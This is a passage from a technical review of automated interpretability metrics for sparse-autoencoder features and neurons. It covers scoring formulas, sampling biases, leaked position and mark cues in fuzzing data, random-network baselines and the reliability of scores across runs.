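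If the feature were active on 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs and the explanation covered 2,000, accuracy would be 0.90 and AUC 0.94. F1 would still be 0.67. In general, if a perfectly explained feature is active on a fraction $\gamma$ of inputs, doubling the labels lowers the scores by

$$\text{accuracy: } \gamma, \qquad \text{balanced accuracy: } \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}, \qquad \text{F1: } \frac{1}{3}$$

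The results on real neurons fit this account. Each bird attribute appears in at least 5 percent of the photos, and extra labels lowered balanced accuracy every time for these units. For GPT-2's output neurons, the drop was large enough to count as a decrease in less than 10 percent of cases. SAE features are often much rarer than the bird attributes, so the formulas that fail here should do worse on them.

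AUC does still put the perfect explanation first, since 0.9995 is less than 1, and the verdicts depend on the required drop of 0.001. When Oikarinen and colleagues lowered it to 0.0001 for one of the image classifiers, the rate for balanced accuracy on extra labels rose from 23 to 99.8 percent. They argue that balanced accuracy will fail at any required drop if the feature is rare enough, while the drop in F1 doesn't depend on rarity. A larger drop is also useful in practice, because a difference of 0.0005 between two explanations would be lost in the noise if the scorer made even a few mistakes or worked from a sample of the inputs.

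### What top-and-random sampling does to a good formula

When Oikarinen and colleagues computed correlation over all inputs, it fell with extra labels 99.9 percent of the time. With top-and-random sampling, it fell 60.3 percent of the time. That figure depends heavily on the bird attributes, where correlation fell about 94 percent of the time. In the other six settings, it fell between 45 and 51 percent of the time, which is about the same as chance.

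Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 50,000 photos, and an explanation covers those and 100 others. Over all the photos, the correlation is 0.71. But suppose the test uses only 50 photos, with 25 drawn from the 100 with the strongest activations and 25 chosen at random. In about 95 percent of such samples, none of the random photos is among the 100 that the explanation wrongly covers, so the broad explanation gets the same labels and the same score as a perfect one. If one of the 100 does turn up, the correlation typically falls only to about 0.96.

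With so many strongly active inputs in the sample, correlation becomes similar to recall. Oikarinen and colleagues think this also explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for explanations that had scored very well in simulation.

The usual tests for detection and fuzzing choose their inactive texts at random, which is enough to cause the same problem even though these tests don't concentrate on the strongest activations. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 of a million texts, and the explanation covers 2,000, including all the active ones. If a test uses 100 active and 100 random inactive texts, there is about a 90 percent chance that none of the inactive texts fit the explanation. A flawless scorer would then give the explanation perfect accuracy, F1 and correlation. Replacing balanced accuracy with F1 would not help, because no text in the test could reveal that the explanation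 is too broad. EleutherAI similarly called random counterexamples a weak signal for precision in 2024, and expected the problem to grow as larger SAEs produce rarer and more specific features.

### Why generated inputs favor narrow explanations

Tests on generated inputs have the opposite problem of missing when an explanation is too narrow, because they test only what the explanation mentions. For the pet neuron, "dog" would score about as well as "pet", since pictures of dogs activate it just as strongly. "Animal" would score lower, because some of the generated pictures would show bears and monkeys.

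In tests that generate inputs from a prompt, only those inputs count as having the concept. If the concept is dogs, some of the control photos may also show dogs, but they are labeled as not showing them. With F1 or correlation, those photos could lower the score of a correct explanation. Researchers therefore tend to use inverse AUC or the mean activation difference, which missing labels barely affect. But labels can also be missing because the explanation is too narrow, so these formulas barely penalize narrow explanations either. CoSy and FADE's clarity measure both use formulas of this kind.

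*SAEExplainer* gives an example from a real SAE feature. Neuronpedia's explanation was that the feature is about web development instructions, but texts written from that explanation didn't activate the feature at all. A narrower explanation, about the programming language Dart and some of its core objects, produced texts with high activations. This is good evidence that the original explanation was too broad, but not that the new one is complete.

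Oikarinen and colleagues suggest catching both kinds of error by measuring precision on generated inputs and recall on natural ones, then combining the two into an F1 score. Huang and colleagues had already done this for neurons in language models. Another option is to have a model label every input, including the controls, instead of relying on the prompts.

They also tried harmonic means of other formulas. The combination of AUC and inverse AUC passed both tests on the idealized neurons. In the earlier test with known functions, its meta-AUPRC on ImageNet classes and superclasses was 0.90, compared with 0.71 for AUC alone and 0.81 for inverse AUC alone. Correlation scored higher, at 0.94. The combination fell slightly short of passing on one image model, where missing labels lowered its score for 89 percent of the hidden neurons.

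A harmonic mean helps only if its two parts have different weaknesses. The harmonic mean of recall and AUC still fails the Extra Labels Test, and InterpScore has the same problem. For the broad explanation in the worked count, InterpScore's two parts, the shares of correct answers on active and inactive texts, are 1 and 0.999, so their harmonic mean is about 0.9995.

### Real categories instead of random labels

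Real explanations don't go wrong at random. An explainer that describes a Siamese cat neuron too broadly will probably label it "cats", not Siamese cats plus an arbitrary set of other photos. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on an ImageNet classifier using categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. For 1,000 class neurons, they replaced the correct class with the smallest category that contains it. For 400 superclass neurons, they replaced the correct superclass with its largest subcategory.

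They call the results "essentially identical", which is true of the pass/fail verdicts. The rates for correlation, F1, IoU and AUPRC all stayed above 90 percent, and no formula that had failed now passed. But some rates changed a lot, possibly because the smallest WordNet category often contains several classes and so more than doubles the number of labels. The broader category lowered balanced accuracy for 65 percent of neurons, while random extra labels had lowered it for none. For AUC, the share rose from 17 to 52 percent. The random version may therefore exaggerate how often these formulas miss a real overly broad explanation, though missing a third or a half of them is still a serious fault.

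### What a pass leaves open

Oikarinen and colleagues present the tests as necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity, for example, passes both tests but is sensitive to added constants. When they added 1 to every activation of the units for bird attributes, its meta-AUPRC fell from 0.90 to 0.04. Their poster recommends only correlation, AUPRC, F1 and IoU.

The tests also compare each spoiled explanation only with the correct one, but in practice people more often have to choose between two imperfect explanations. In the worked count, the broad and narrow explanations both have an F1 of 0.67 and a correlation of about 0.71, and which is more useful depends on the purpose.

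A larger limitation is that these tests, like most of the meta-AUPRC settings, take their labels from the dataset and so leave out the scorer's mistakes. Suppose the scorer marks 1 percent of the inputs that don't fit an explanation as fitting it. For the feature that is active on 10 of 10,000 inputs, this adds about 100 false positives. The F1 of the perfect explanation falls from 1 to 0.17, and that of the broad one from 0.67 to 0.15, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.33 to about 0.01. F1 penalizes the scorer's false positives as heavily as the explanation's, so a low F1 for a rare feature may reflect the scorer's errors more than the explanation's. Even a formula that passes these tests therefore needs a very accurate scorer.

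### Finding the inputs that matter

The formulas that pass also need labels for all inputs, or for a fair sample of them, which is expensive for rare features. Ten million tokens make 312,500 excerpts of 32 tokens. Having Llama 70B label all of them for one explanation would cost about $18 at the prices in Paulo and colleagues' estimate, or about $1.8 million for 100,000 features.

To fix this, Oikarinen and colleagues oversample active inputs and correct for it, as in importance sampling, but that alone isn't enough. In the detection example with a million texts, each of the 100 inactive test texts represents 9,990 inactive texts. The true precision of the broad explanation is 0.5, but the corrected estimate is 1 if none of the 100 texts fits the explanation and 0.09 if one does. A useful estimate requires sampling more of the inactive texts that fit the explanation, which means guessing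 in advance which texts those are.

The importance sampling in *Beyond Top Activations* relies on such a guess from SigLIP, and it helps more when the guess is better. In a simulation with 180 photos per neuron, for concepts that SigLIP recognized almost perfectly, the average error in the estimated correlation was 68 percent of the true value with uniform sampling and 9 percent with guided sampling. For concepts that it recognized little better than chance, the error was about 27 percent with either method. Sampling by the neuron's activation alone also beat uniform sampling, so the method can still help when no labeler like SigLIP is available. These results are for image models. For text features, similarity between the embeddings of the explanation and each text might serve as the first guess, but Oikarinen and colleagues didn't test that.

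Some researchers working on text features choose harder counterexamples instead. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each explanation on up to 50 active texts, 50 random inactive texts, and up to 50 more inactive texts in which a similar feature is active. Two features count as similar if they add nearly the same vector when the SAE rebuilds the model's activations. If one feature responds to "stop" after "don't" and a similar one responds to "stop" in other places, these extra texts would show that "the word 'stop'" is too broad an explanation for the first feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues also recommend hard counterexamples, together with active texts that the explainer hasn't seen.

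A score on hard counterexamples does not estimate the score on ordinary text, because it depends on how close the feature's neighbors are. A feature in a large SAE may have many near neighbors, so a good explanation of it could score lower than a vague explanation of a feature in a small SAE. It is therefore better to report results on random and hard counterexamples separately, as *Massive Activations* does, than to merge them into one score.

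## Scores that can be earned without reading the explanation

A good formula and hard test texts don't help much if a scorer can find the right answers without the explanation. Translation researchers look for a similar problem with sentinel metrics, which Perrella and colleagues introduced in 2024. Like other metrics, sentinels are trained on years of human ratings. But one is given only the source text, one only the translation, and one only the human reference, so none of them can determine whether a translation means the same as its source.

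If a sentinel ranks above real metrics, the meta-evaluation is rewarding something other than good judgment of translations. These are the sentinels' results on the English–German data from WMT24, as Dilanni and Deutsch report them, with the rank among 26 metrics in parentheses:

| The sentinel sees only | Pearson per segment, averaged | Pooled Pearson | $\text{acc}_{eq}$ | PDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
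| the translation | 0.298 (11) | 0.306 (10) | 0.517 (6) | 0.223 (16) |
| the source | 0.000 (25) | 0.262 (13) | 0.429 (25) | 0.000 (25) |
| the reference | 0.000 (25) | 0.246 (15) | 0.429 (25) | 0.000 (25) |

The source and reference sentinels give every translation of a segment the same score, so they should rank last. Under pooled Pearson, however, the source sentinel beats BLEU, chrF, BERTScore and YiSi-1, which all use the translation. It has presumably learned which texts are hard to translate, and this helps under pooling, which compares translations of different segments. A further test by Dilanni and Deutsch supports this explanation. For each segment, they added the same random number to the human scores of all its translations. Of the four statistics, only pooled Pearson got worse.

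The translation sentinel is a less clear-cut case, because fluency is part of quality and a metric that detects clumsy German deserves some credit. But under $\text{acc}_{eq}$ it ranks sixth, five places above COMET-22, even though COMET-22 can also compare the translation with a reference. Dilanni and Deutsch think the sentinel detects many small fluency errors that annotators penalize only lightly.

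Researchers could build the same kinds of sentinel for feature explanations. One might use only the number of different words that activate the feature, and another only the length of the explanation. Explanation scores also carry a risk that translation metrics mostly don't, because a program cuts, marks and mixes the texts that a scorer gets, and the way it does this can give away the answers.

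### Rules that only look at the marks

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tested how well rules can do on public scoring data without using the explanation or even the words in the texts. The rules use the positions of tokens, the marks on them, and which text each token belongs to.

Most of the data came from Neuronpedia, which stores the results of past fuzzing runs. Chen drew 500 random features of an SAE for GPT-2 small, which had 1,001 runs between them, nearly all by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. Each feature has 20 active texts and five inactive ones, usually 17 tokens long. Neuronpedia's program cuts the active texts around the strongest activation, so the peak is on the middle token 91.3 percent of the time. Fuzzing marks the most active tokens, so the middle token of an active text nearly always has a mark. In Chen's reconstruction, the middle token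 of an inactive text almost never has one.

The rule "answer yes if the middle token has a mark" reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models, which had the explanation and the text, averaged 0.838.

The figure of 0.979 depends on a reconstruction, because the stored runs don't include the marks. Chen rebuilt them from the program's code and had to infer which version had produced the runs. That version resets its random number generator before it marks an inactive text, so the marks always land in the same places. When Chen assumed random places instead, the rule's expected score fell to 0.880, and its lead over the language models was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.16). A drop of about this size makes sense because inactive texts have 3.6 marks on average, so the middle one of 17 tokens would get a mark by chance about a fifth of the time.

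Counting the marks avoids this uncertainty. In active texts, the program marks only tokens with at least 30 percent of the text's peak activation, which gives 1.9 marks on average. In every inactive text, it marks as many tokens as the feature's active texts have with any activation, on average, rounded up. If that average is 3.2, every inactive text gets four marks. The rule "answer yes unless the text has that number of marks" scored 0.969, regardless of where the marks were. According to Neuronpedia's description of the method, both kinds of text have the same proportion of marked tokens, but in these runs they didn't.

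Other programs give away the answers in other ways:

| Fuzzing items | Answer yes if | Balanced accuracy of the rule | Language models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | the middle token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | the number of marks differs from the inactive texts' number | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | the number of marks differs from the inactive texts' number | 0.981 | 0.794 |
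| delphi, default setting | token 24 has no mark | 0.978 | not run |
| delphi, centered texts | the last token has no mark | 0.994 | not run |

The Gemma result comes from only 27 runs on 12 features. Its texts are 127 tokens long and the peak can be anywhere in them, so the middle-token rule scored just 0.552, but counting still worked.

EleutherAI's current scoring library, delphi, no longer centers its 32-token texts on the peak by default, but it always marks token 24 (counting from 0) in an inactive text. Chen chose the last-token rule for centered texts after seeing the data, so 0.994 is somewhat optimistic. Chen also noticed that delphi uses the same random seed to draw texts for the explainer and for the test, so the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 test texts for every feature. SAEBench centers its texts, but it uses detection and shows them without marks, so these rules can't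 be applied there.

### How much the marks can give away

There is a limit to how well a rule can do if it only uses something like the number of marks. Let $p_+(s)$ be the share of active texts with the value $s$, and $p_-(s)$ the share of inactive texts with it. The total variation distance (TV) measures how different the two distributions are, and it limits the balanced accuracy (BA):

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_s \left|p_+(s)-p_-(s)\right|, \qquad \text{BA} \le \frac{1+\text{TV}}{2}$$

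Suppose these are the numbers of marks for one feature:

| Number of marks | Active texts | Inactive texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 0% |
| 3 | 10% | 0% |
| 4 | 10% | 100% |

TV is (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.9, so no rule based on the count can score above 0.95. The rule "answer yes unless there are four marks" reaches that limit because it gets 90 percent of the active texts and all the inactive ones right. In delphi's default setting, token 24 has a mark in every inactive text and in 4.3 percent of active ones. TV is then 0.957 and the limit is 0.978, which the rule reached.

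If both kinds of text had the same distribution of marks, TV would be 0 and every such rule would score 0.5. A language model could still score higher by reading the marked words.

### Position and order in simulation

Centered texts would also be a problem for simulation. Suppose a feature is active on the middle token of 20 texts, equally strongly each time, and on no tokens in five others. A simulator that predicts 1 for the middle token of all 25 texts and 0 for every other token gets a correlation of 0.89. On Neuronpedia's texts for the 500 features, the same prediction had an average correlation of about 0.73. Neuronpedia doesn't store simulation scores for these features, so this only shows what a simulator could get from position alone.

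For each neuron, OpenAI's published simulation files list the five texts that activate it most strongly before the random ones, so the order of the texts helps predict activations without the explanation. Chen took 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL and predicted 1 for every token in the first five texts and 0 for the rest. This scored 0.227 on average, while GPT-4's published simulations scored 0.160. Chen thought of the rule after seeing the data. GPT-4 never saw the order, so it can't have used the rule.

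The rule works because a pooled correlation rewards two skills. One is telling which texts activate the feature, and the other is telling which tokens within a text do. The correlation splits into a part for each:

$$r = \underbrace{r_w\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}}_{\text{within texts}} + \underbrace{\eta\,\hat\eta\,r_b}_{\text{between texts}}$$

Here $\eta^2$ is the share of the variance in real activations that comes from differences between the texts' averages, and $\hat\eta^2$ is the same share for the predictions. $r_b$ is the correlation between the real and predicted averages, with longer texts counting more. $r_w$ is the correlation that remains after subtracting each text's average from its tokens. Two invented predictions for a pair of four-token texts show the difference:

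| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Within texts | Between texts | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real activations | 0, 6, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | | | |
| Prediction A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Prediction B | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 |

Predictions A and B have similar total scores, though they get different things right. Prediction A identifies the right text but gives no information about which of its tokens are most active. Prediction B identifies the most active token but fails to predict that the feature is inactive in the second text.

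A prediction that stays constant within each text can score at most $\eta$, which averaged 0.288 on OpenAI's data. GPT-4 scored 0.160, which is too low to show that it could pick out individual tokens unless the score is split. With the split, its $r_w$ was 0.143, so it had some skill at this. A simulator can also earn the part between texts legitimately, by reading the explanation and recognizing which texts are on topic.

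The split also matters when comparing simulators. Chen ran the same 400 neurons through Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answer options instead of writing text. Jev scored 0.197, 0.037 more than GPT-4, but 0.027 of that lead came from differences between texts. By rank correlation, Jev had no lead (0.074, against 0.083 for GPT-4).

### Whether the cues change the results

A rule's success shows that the test items can be classified without the explanation, but it doesn't show that the scorers used that rule. A language model using the middle-token rule would have scored about 0.98, and Neuronpedia's scorers were well below that. Chen also looked at the few texts where the rule gives the wrong answer, 16 for each of three scorers. Eleven were active texts without a mark in the middle, and the scorers accepted nine or ten of them. They also rejected all five inactive texts that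 did have one. The sample is tiny, but the scorers don't seem to have followed the middle-token rule.

The number of marks is harder to rule out as a cue. The scorers did better on features where the counting rule also did better, with rank correlations of about 0.3. They may have used the count, or some features may have sharper activations that make both tasks easier.

People choosing features mainly need to know whether the cues change the ranking. Chen tested this on 49 features by having Jev simulate each one on Neuronpedia's centered texts and on new texts without the position cue. Chen decided before the analysis to count the cue as harmful if Jev's scores on the centered texts correlated more strongly with the middle-token prediction's scores than with Jev's scores on the new texts. The rank correlations were 0.512 and 0.732 respectively, so the test did not show harm.

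The test wouldn't have detected a moderate effect, though. On artificial rankings that mixed the two influences, it reported harm consistently only when the position cue had a weight of at least 0.7. The correlation of 0.732 is also too low for the two sets of texts to differ only by chance. Chen split each set in half and estimated ceilings of 0.925 and 0.888. Some features did change rank, but the clean texts were also longer and had a larger share of random text, so the position cue may not be the reason.

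The level of the scores changed more clearly. Jev averaged 0.478 on the centered texts and 0.331 on the clean ones, where 44 of the 49 features scored lower. It is therefore risky to compare scores from different programs, even if each program ranks its own features well.

### Giving the scorer the wrong explanation

A shuffled-explanation control repeats the scoring with explanations that belong to other features. Any score that remains can't come from a correct explanation. On the clean texts, Jev's score fell from 0.331 to 0.013 and the score of the open model Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.194 to 0.019, so both models were clearly using the explanations.

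Chen also compared Jev and Llama with predictions made without the explanations on the same texts. The best single position for all 49 features scored 0.015. Two other predictions used the real activations, which a legitimate rule could not do. One used each text's average activation and scored 0.166, and the other used the best position for each feature and scored 0.171. Jev scored higher than both at 0.331, of which 0.285 came from telling tokens apart within texts. Llama's average was only slightly higher than those two scores, and it beat the best-position prediction on just 25 of the 49 features.

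The shuffled control can underestimate how much of a score can be earned without an explanation. Chen trained a small model to predict activations from explanations and Neuronpedia's centered texts. It scored 0.526 on new features, and shuffling the explanations reduced its score to 31 percent of that. But the same kind of model, trained with no explanations, scored 0.438, or 83 percent of the original score. Wrong explanations probably mislead a model that has learned to rely on explanations, which lowers its score more than leaving them out would.

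Passing the control is also weak evidence that an explanation is good. For the feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the explanation "the word 'stop'" would easily beat a random one, even though it is too broad.

### Repairing the test items

Chen built the clean texts to remove the position cue. For nearly every feature, they consist of five 64-token passages of ordinary web text in which the feature is active at a randomly chosen position, plus five random passages. Predicting activity on the middle token scores 0.003 on these texts. An earlier approach joined four of Neuronpedia's texts into one passage, but this only moved the cue, because the peaks were then in the middle of each piece. A prediction that used those four positions scored 0.496, slightly more than Jev's 0.476.

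New texts also need new activations, which are easy to compute incorrectly. GPT-2 gives abnormally large internal values to whatever comes first, so a marker for the beginning of the text has to come before the first word. The activations Chen recomputed on Neuronpedia's texts had a median correlation of 0.978 with the stored ones when he included the marker, and 0.082 when he left it out.

Chen worked out a fix for the marks but did not build or test it. Each inactive text would copy its marks from a random active text of the same feature. TV would then be 0, so no rule based only on the marks could beat chance on average. Copied marks might still land on a word like "of" or on half a name, and a scorer might recognize that placement as arbitrary without using the explanation.

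Even the clean set contains the cue that comes from mixing highly active and random texts. To address this, Chen recommends reporting the within-text part of the correlation separately. Chen also recommends publishing the score of the best rule that doesn't use the explanation next to every automated score, which takes almost no compute because the rules don't need a language model.

### Features of networks that never learned anything

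Even if the scorer reads the explanation and answers correctly, the feature may have nothing to do with what the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of these models with random weights. Some of these versions were the models before training. For the others, the researchers replaced each trained weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

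Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 features per SAE and scored the explanations by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. The gap between them was wider in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found in 2023 that scores did separate trained from random single-layer transformers.

The study also included a control that should score poorly. It kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random input vector every time it appeared, so the same word had no consistent representation. The control's scores were close to chance. This is also some evidence against the worry about marks. The study used delphi, and if its version of delphi placed marks as Chen describes and Llama had relied on them, the control should have scored well.

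The scores still seem to be meaningful, even though they overlap too much to distinguish a trained network from a random one, because features in a random network can also follow real patterns in the text. In an untrained model, one feature was active on "papers" and another on "trainers", in the sense of either shoes or people. A network with random weights still turns the same word into similar activations each time, and an SAE can detect this similarity. If a sparse set of causes $z$ produces the input $x = Dz$ (plus some noise), then multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives $WDz$, which has the same sparse causes. "The word 'papers'" is a true description of a real pattern, so it should get a high score for input faithfulness.

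Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each feature's activation over different tokens. If a token accounts for a share $p_i$ of a feature's total activation in its strongest examples, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A feature that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. Features of random networks tended to have low entropy, and the explanations of those with higher entropy tended to score worse. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, and some features had both high entropy and high scores. These features respond to many different words with something in common. The average score does not show this difference between random and trained networks.

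The result therefore counts mainly against using a high average score as evidence that an SAE has found what the model learned. Heap and colleagues make the same distinction and don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. But their examples raise some doubt about the explanations. One random network had a feature for the token "Stark", as in Tony Stark and Starkville, which the explainer described as nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

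### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and made part of the SAE random instead. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the vector that each feature adds to the rebuilt activations. They tested one version with a fixed random decoder, one with a fixed random encoder, and one in which each decoder vector could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

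For each version, GPT-4o mini explained 200 features of Gemma 2 2B and then scored the explanations by detection, using 50 active and 50 random inactive texts. The ordinary SAE averaged 0.90 and the third version 0.88. Each figure comes from a single training run. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a high score isn't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

That is a fair conclusion, but these SAEs were only partly random. Detection depends only on when a feature is active, and the encoder in the 0.88 version was free to learn that. The decoder wasn't very random either. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that starting point, while two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The researchers calculate that an arbitrary direction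 has practically no chance of falling within the permitted range, but the vectors may not need to match a direction exactly. The extra freedom also improved reconstruction of the activations, with the third version explaining 79 percent of their variance, compared with 57 percent for the better of the fixed random decoders.

The version with a random encoder is the more relevant comparison for explanation scores because its activation patterns were random apart from a learned threshold. Only about 30 percent of its features scored above 0.7, so detection scores do seem to be lower when features have no clear pattern. Some features still scored well, which isn't surprising because a few of the dictionary's 73,728 random directions will line up with something describable.

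The test may also partly explain the small gap between 0.88 and 0.90. Random inactive texts rarely reveal that an explanation is too broad, so sharper features would do little to raise an SAE's score. Repeating the comparison with texts that activate similar features would help test this.

### Leaving out the explanation

Features can also be scored directly. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose do this with the intruder task, in which the rater sees five texts and tries to pick the one that doesn't activate the feature. Differences between explainers can't affect the result, and a feature can score well even if nobody can put its pattern into words.

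People and models agree closely on this task. Across 56 features of a small language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human accuracy. In a smaller comparison on 40 features, two people correlated with each other at 0.87, and Claude correlated with them at 0.86 and 0.69. These figures are rough because the human raters were the authors, and in the smaller comparison they saw only three to five sets of texts per feature. The 0.85 is still higher than the 0.59 to 0.69 that Paulo and colleagues found between human ratings and scores of explanations, although people in that study rated explanations instead of doing the scorer's task.

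A version that needs less compute adapts embedding scoring, using a small model to compare each text with active and inactive examples instead of with an explanation. It worked poorly. Except for the strongest activations, the AUCs were close to 0.5, and the correlation with human accuracy on the intruder task was 0.48, compared with 0.84 for Claude. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the small model attends too little to the marked tokens.

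The intruder task also uses marks, so it needs the same checks as fuzzing. The intruder has marks on random tokens, and the number of marks is the average for the active texts, rounded down. This avoids the excess of marks in Neuronpedia's runs, but the number in each active text can differ from the average, so for some features a rule that only counts marks might do better than the 20 percent expected from guessing.

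Removing the explanation also wouldn't distinguish trained networks from random ones. An intruder question is easy when four texts have "papers" marked and the fifth has some other word marked, whether or not the network has learned anything.

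## Whether the same feature gets the same score twice

Even with clean test items and a sound formula, a feature's score depends on the texts used, the explanation tested and the particular run of the scorer. An explanation that scored 0.70 might have scored 0.60 on other texts. If this chance variation is as large as the real differences between features, the scores can't rank features reliably. They also can't agree closely with human ratings, which don't share the same chance variation.

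### Stable averages, unstable features

Here are three invented runs of the same scoring procedure on five features:

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| E | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

For someone choosing features, run 3 agrees with run 1 better than run 2 does, because it ranks the features in the same order, while run 2 moves the best feature to fourth place. The averages don't show this, since runs 1 and 2 have the same average and run 3 has a different one.

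The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much of the variance in scores comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

It is 1 if every feature gets its own score again in every run, and 0 if all the differences are noise. The simplest estimate from $k$ runs, the one-way version, is

$$\text{ICC}(1) = \frac{MSB - MSW}{MSB + (k-1)\,MSW}$$

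$MSB$ is $k$ times the variance of the features' averages, and $MSW$ is the variance of each feature's scores across runs, averaged over features. For runs 1 and 2, $MSB$ is 0.0225 and $MSW$ is 0.022, so the ICC is 0.01. By a common convention, ICC values below 0.5 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are good.

For runs 1 and 3, the same one-way formula gives only 0.05 because it counts the drop of 0.30 in every score as noise. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, compare this formula with two versions that treat such a shift separately. For these runs, the consistency version ignores the shift and gives 1, while the absolute agreement version counts it as a separate error and gives 0.36. Liljequist et al. advise against using the one-way formula when consistency is clearly higher than agreement.

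Top-$k$ Jaccard lift looks only at the features that someone would pick. If $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the $k$ highest-scoring features in two runs, the Jaccard index $J_k$ is the IoU of the two lists. Dividing it by roughly what chance would give for $N$ features produces the lift:

$$J_k = \frac{|T_A \cap T_B|}{|T_A \cup T_B|}, \qquad \text{lift} = \frac{J_k}{k/(2N-k)}$$

The top two features are A and B in run 1, and B and D in run 2. $J_2$ is 1/3 and the value expected by chance is 1/4, so the lift is 1.33. A lift of 1 means the lists overlap no more than random ones would.

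### Changing one choice at a time

Van der Ben and colleagues applied these measures to SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B. They aimed for about 250 active features per experiment and computed four scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and FADE's purity. Each experiment changed one choice:

- The corpus was the Pile (the collection used to train the SAEs), the web-text collection C4, Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub. Each corpus had 10,000 texts of 32 tokens and led to its own explanations.
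- For each of five draws, the program picked ten texts at random from the 100 that activated a feature most strongly, and the explainer wrote a new explanation.
- The explainer was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- For the paraphrases, Gemini Flash reworded each explanation three times, and the scorer tested all four versions on the same texts.

These are the ICCs, with Pythia first and Apertus second:

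| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corpus | 0.028 / 0.155 | 0.151 / 0.414 | 0.076 / 0.018 | 0.122 / 0.110 |
| Draw | −0.021 / −0.049 | 0.178 / 0.071 | 0.349 / 0.162 | −0.010 / −0.078 |
| Explainer | 0.568 / 0.435 | 0.747 / 0.846 | 0.295 / 0.129 | 0.480 / 0.289 |
| Paraphrase | 0.860 / 0.930 | 0.824 / 0.926 | 0.240 / 0.267 | 0.650 / 0.849 |

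Rewording an explanation made little difference to its simulation and detection scores, including when GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases. Using new texts made a large difference to every score. On Pythia, the lifts imply that the top-ten lists for detection shared about nine features when only the wording changed, but fewer than one on average when the texts changed.

Rewording substantially changed only the fuzzing scores, and van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on fuzzing alone. But their average fuzzing scores on Pythia were between 0.53 and 0.57, barely above the 0.50 expected from guessing, while Paulo and colleagues got a median of 0.76. Scores so close to chance contain little signal to reproduce, so the low ICCs may be due more to this version of fuzzing than to the method itself.

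Detection has a related problem, because with ten active and ten inactive texts, a single answer moves the score by 0.05. The ICC and the published standard deviations for Pythia imply that noise moved a feature's score by about that much from draw to draw. The real differences between features had a standard deviation of only about 0.024. If it had been 0.10, the same noise would have given an ICC of 0.80. The ICC of 0.178 therefore depends on this test and this pool of features, and a longer test or a more varied pool would give a higher value.

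Psychologists have found the same problem when testing people. In the Stroop task, people take longer to name the color of the ink when the word itself names a different color. The average delay is easy to reproduce, but repeating the test often ranks the participants quite differently. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) named this puzzle in *The reliability paradox*. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, explains that it comes from confusing the amount of noise with the amount of noise relative to the differences between people. If an effect is nearly the same size in everyone, a test can measure the average reliably but still rank people poorly.

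### A shift that affects every feature

An ICC can come out negative by chance, or because whole runs shift up or down, as in run 3 above. It estimates a share of variance, which can't be negative, and Liljequist and colleagues call a negative ICC(1) simply a bad estimate. The negative values therefore don't support Van der Ben and colleagues' reading that the feature rankings are "less consistent than chance".

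The averages for simulation did shift, and by a lot:

| Draw | Pythia | Apertus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.206 | 0.151 |
| 1 | 0.273 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.522 | 0.459 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.085 |
| 4 | −0.124 | −0.128 |

If each feature had its own random draw, the average over about 240 features should move by only about 0.02, but it moved by more than 0.6, and in nearly the same way on two unrelated models. Purity shows a similar pattern. Something about each numbered draw must have affected all the features together. One possibility is that the program reused the same random seed for every feature. Draw 4 would then pick texts at the same places in each feature's ranking and present them in the same order, and any order bias in the scorer would push all the correlations in the same direction. Van der Ben and colleagues don't discuss the shift, so this is a guess.

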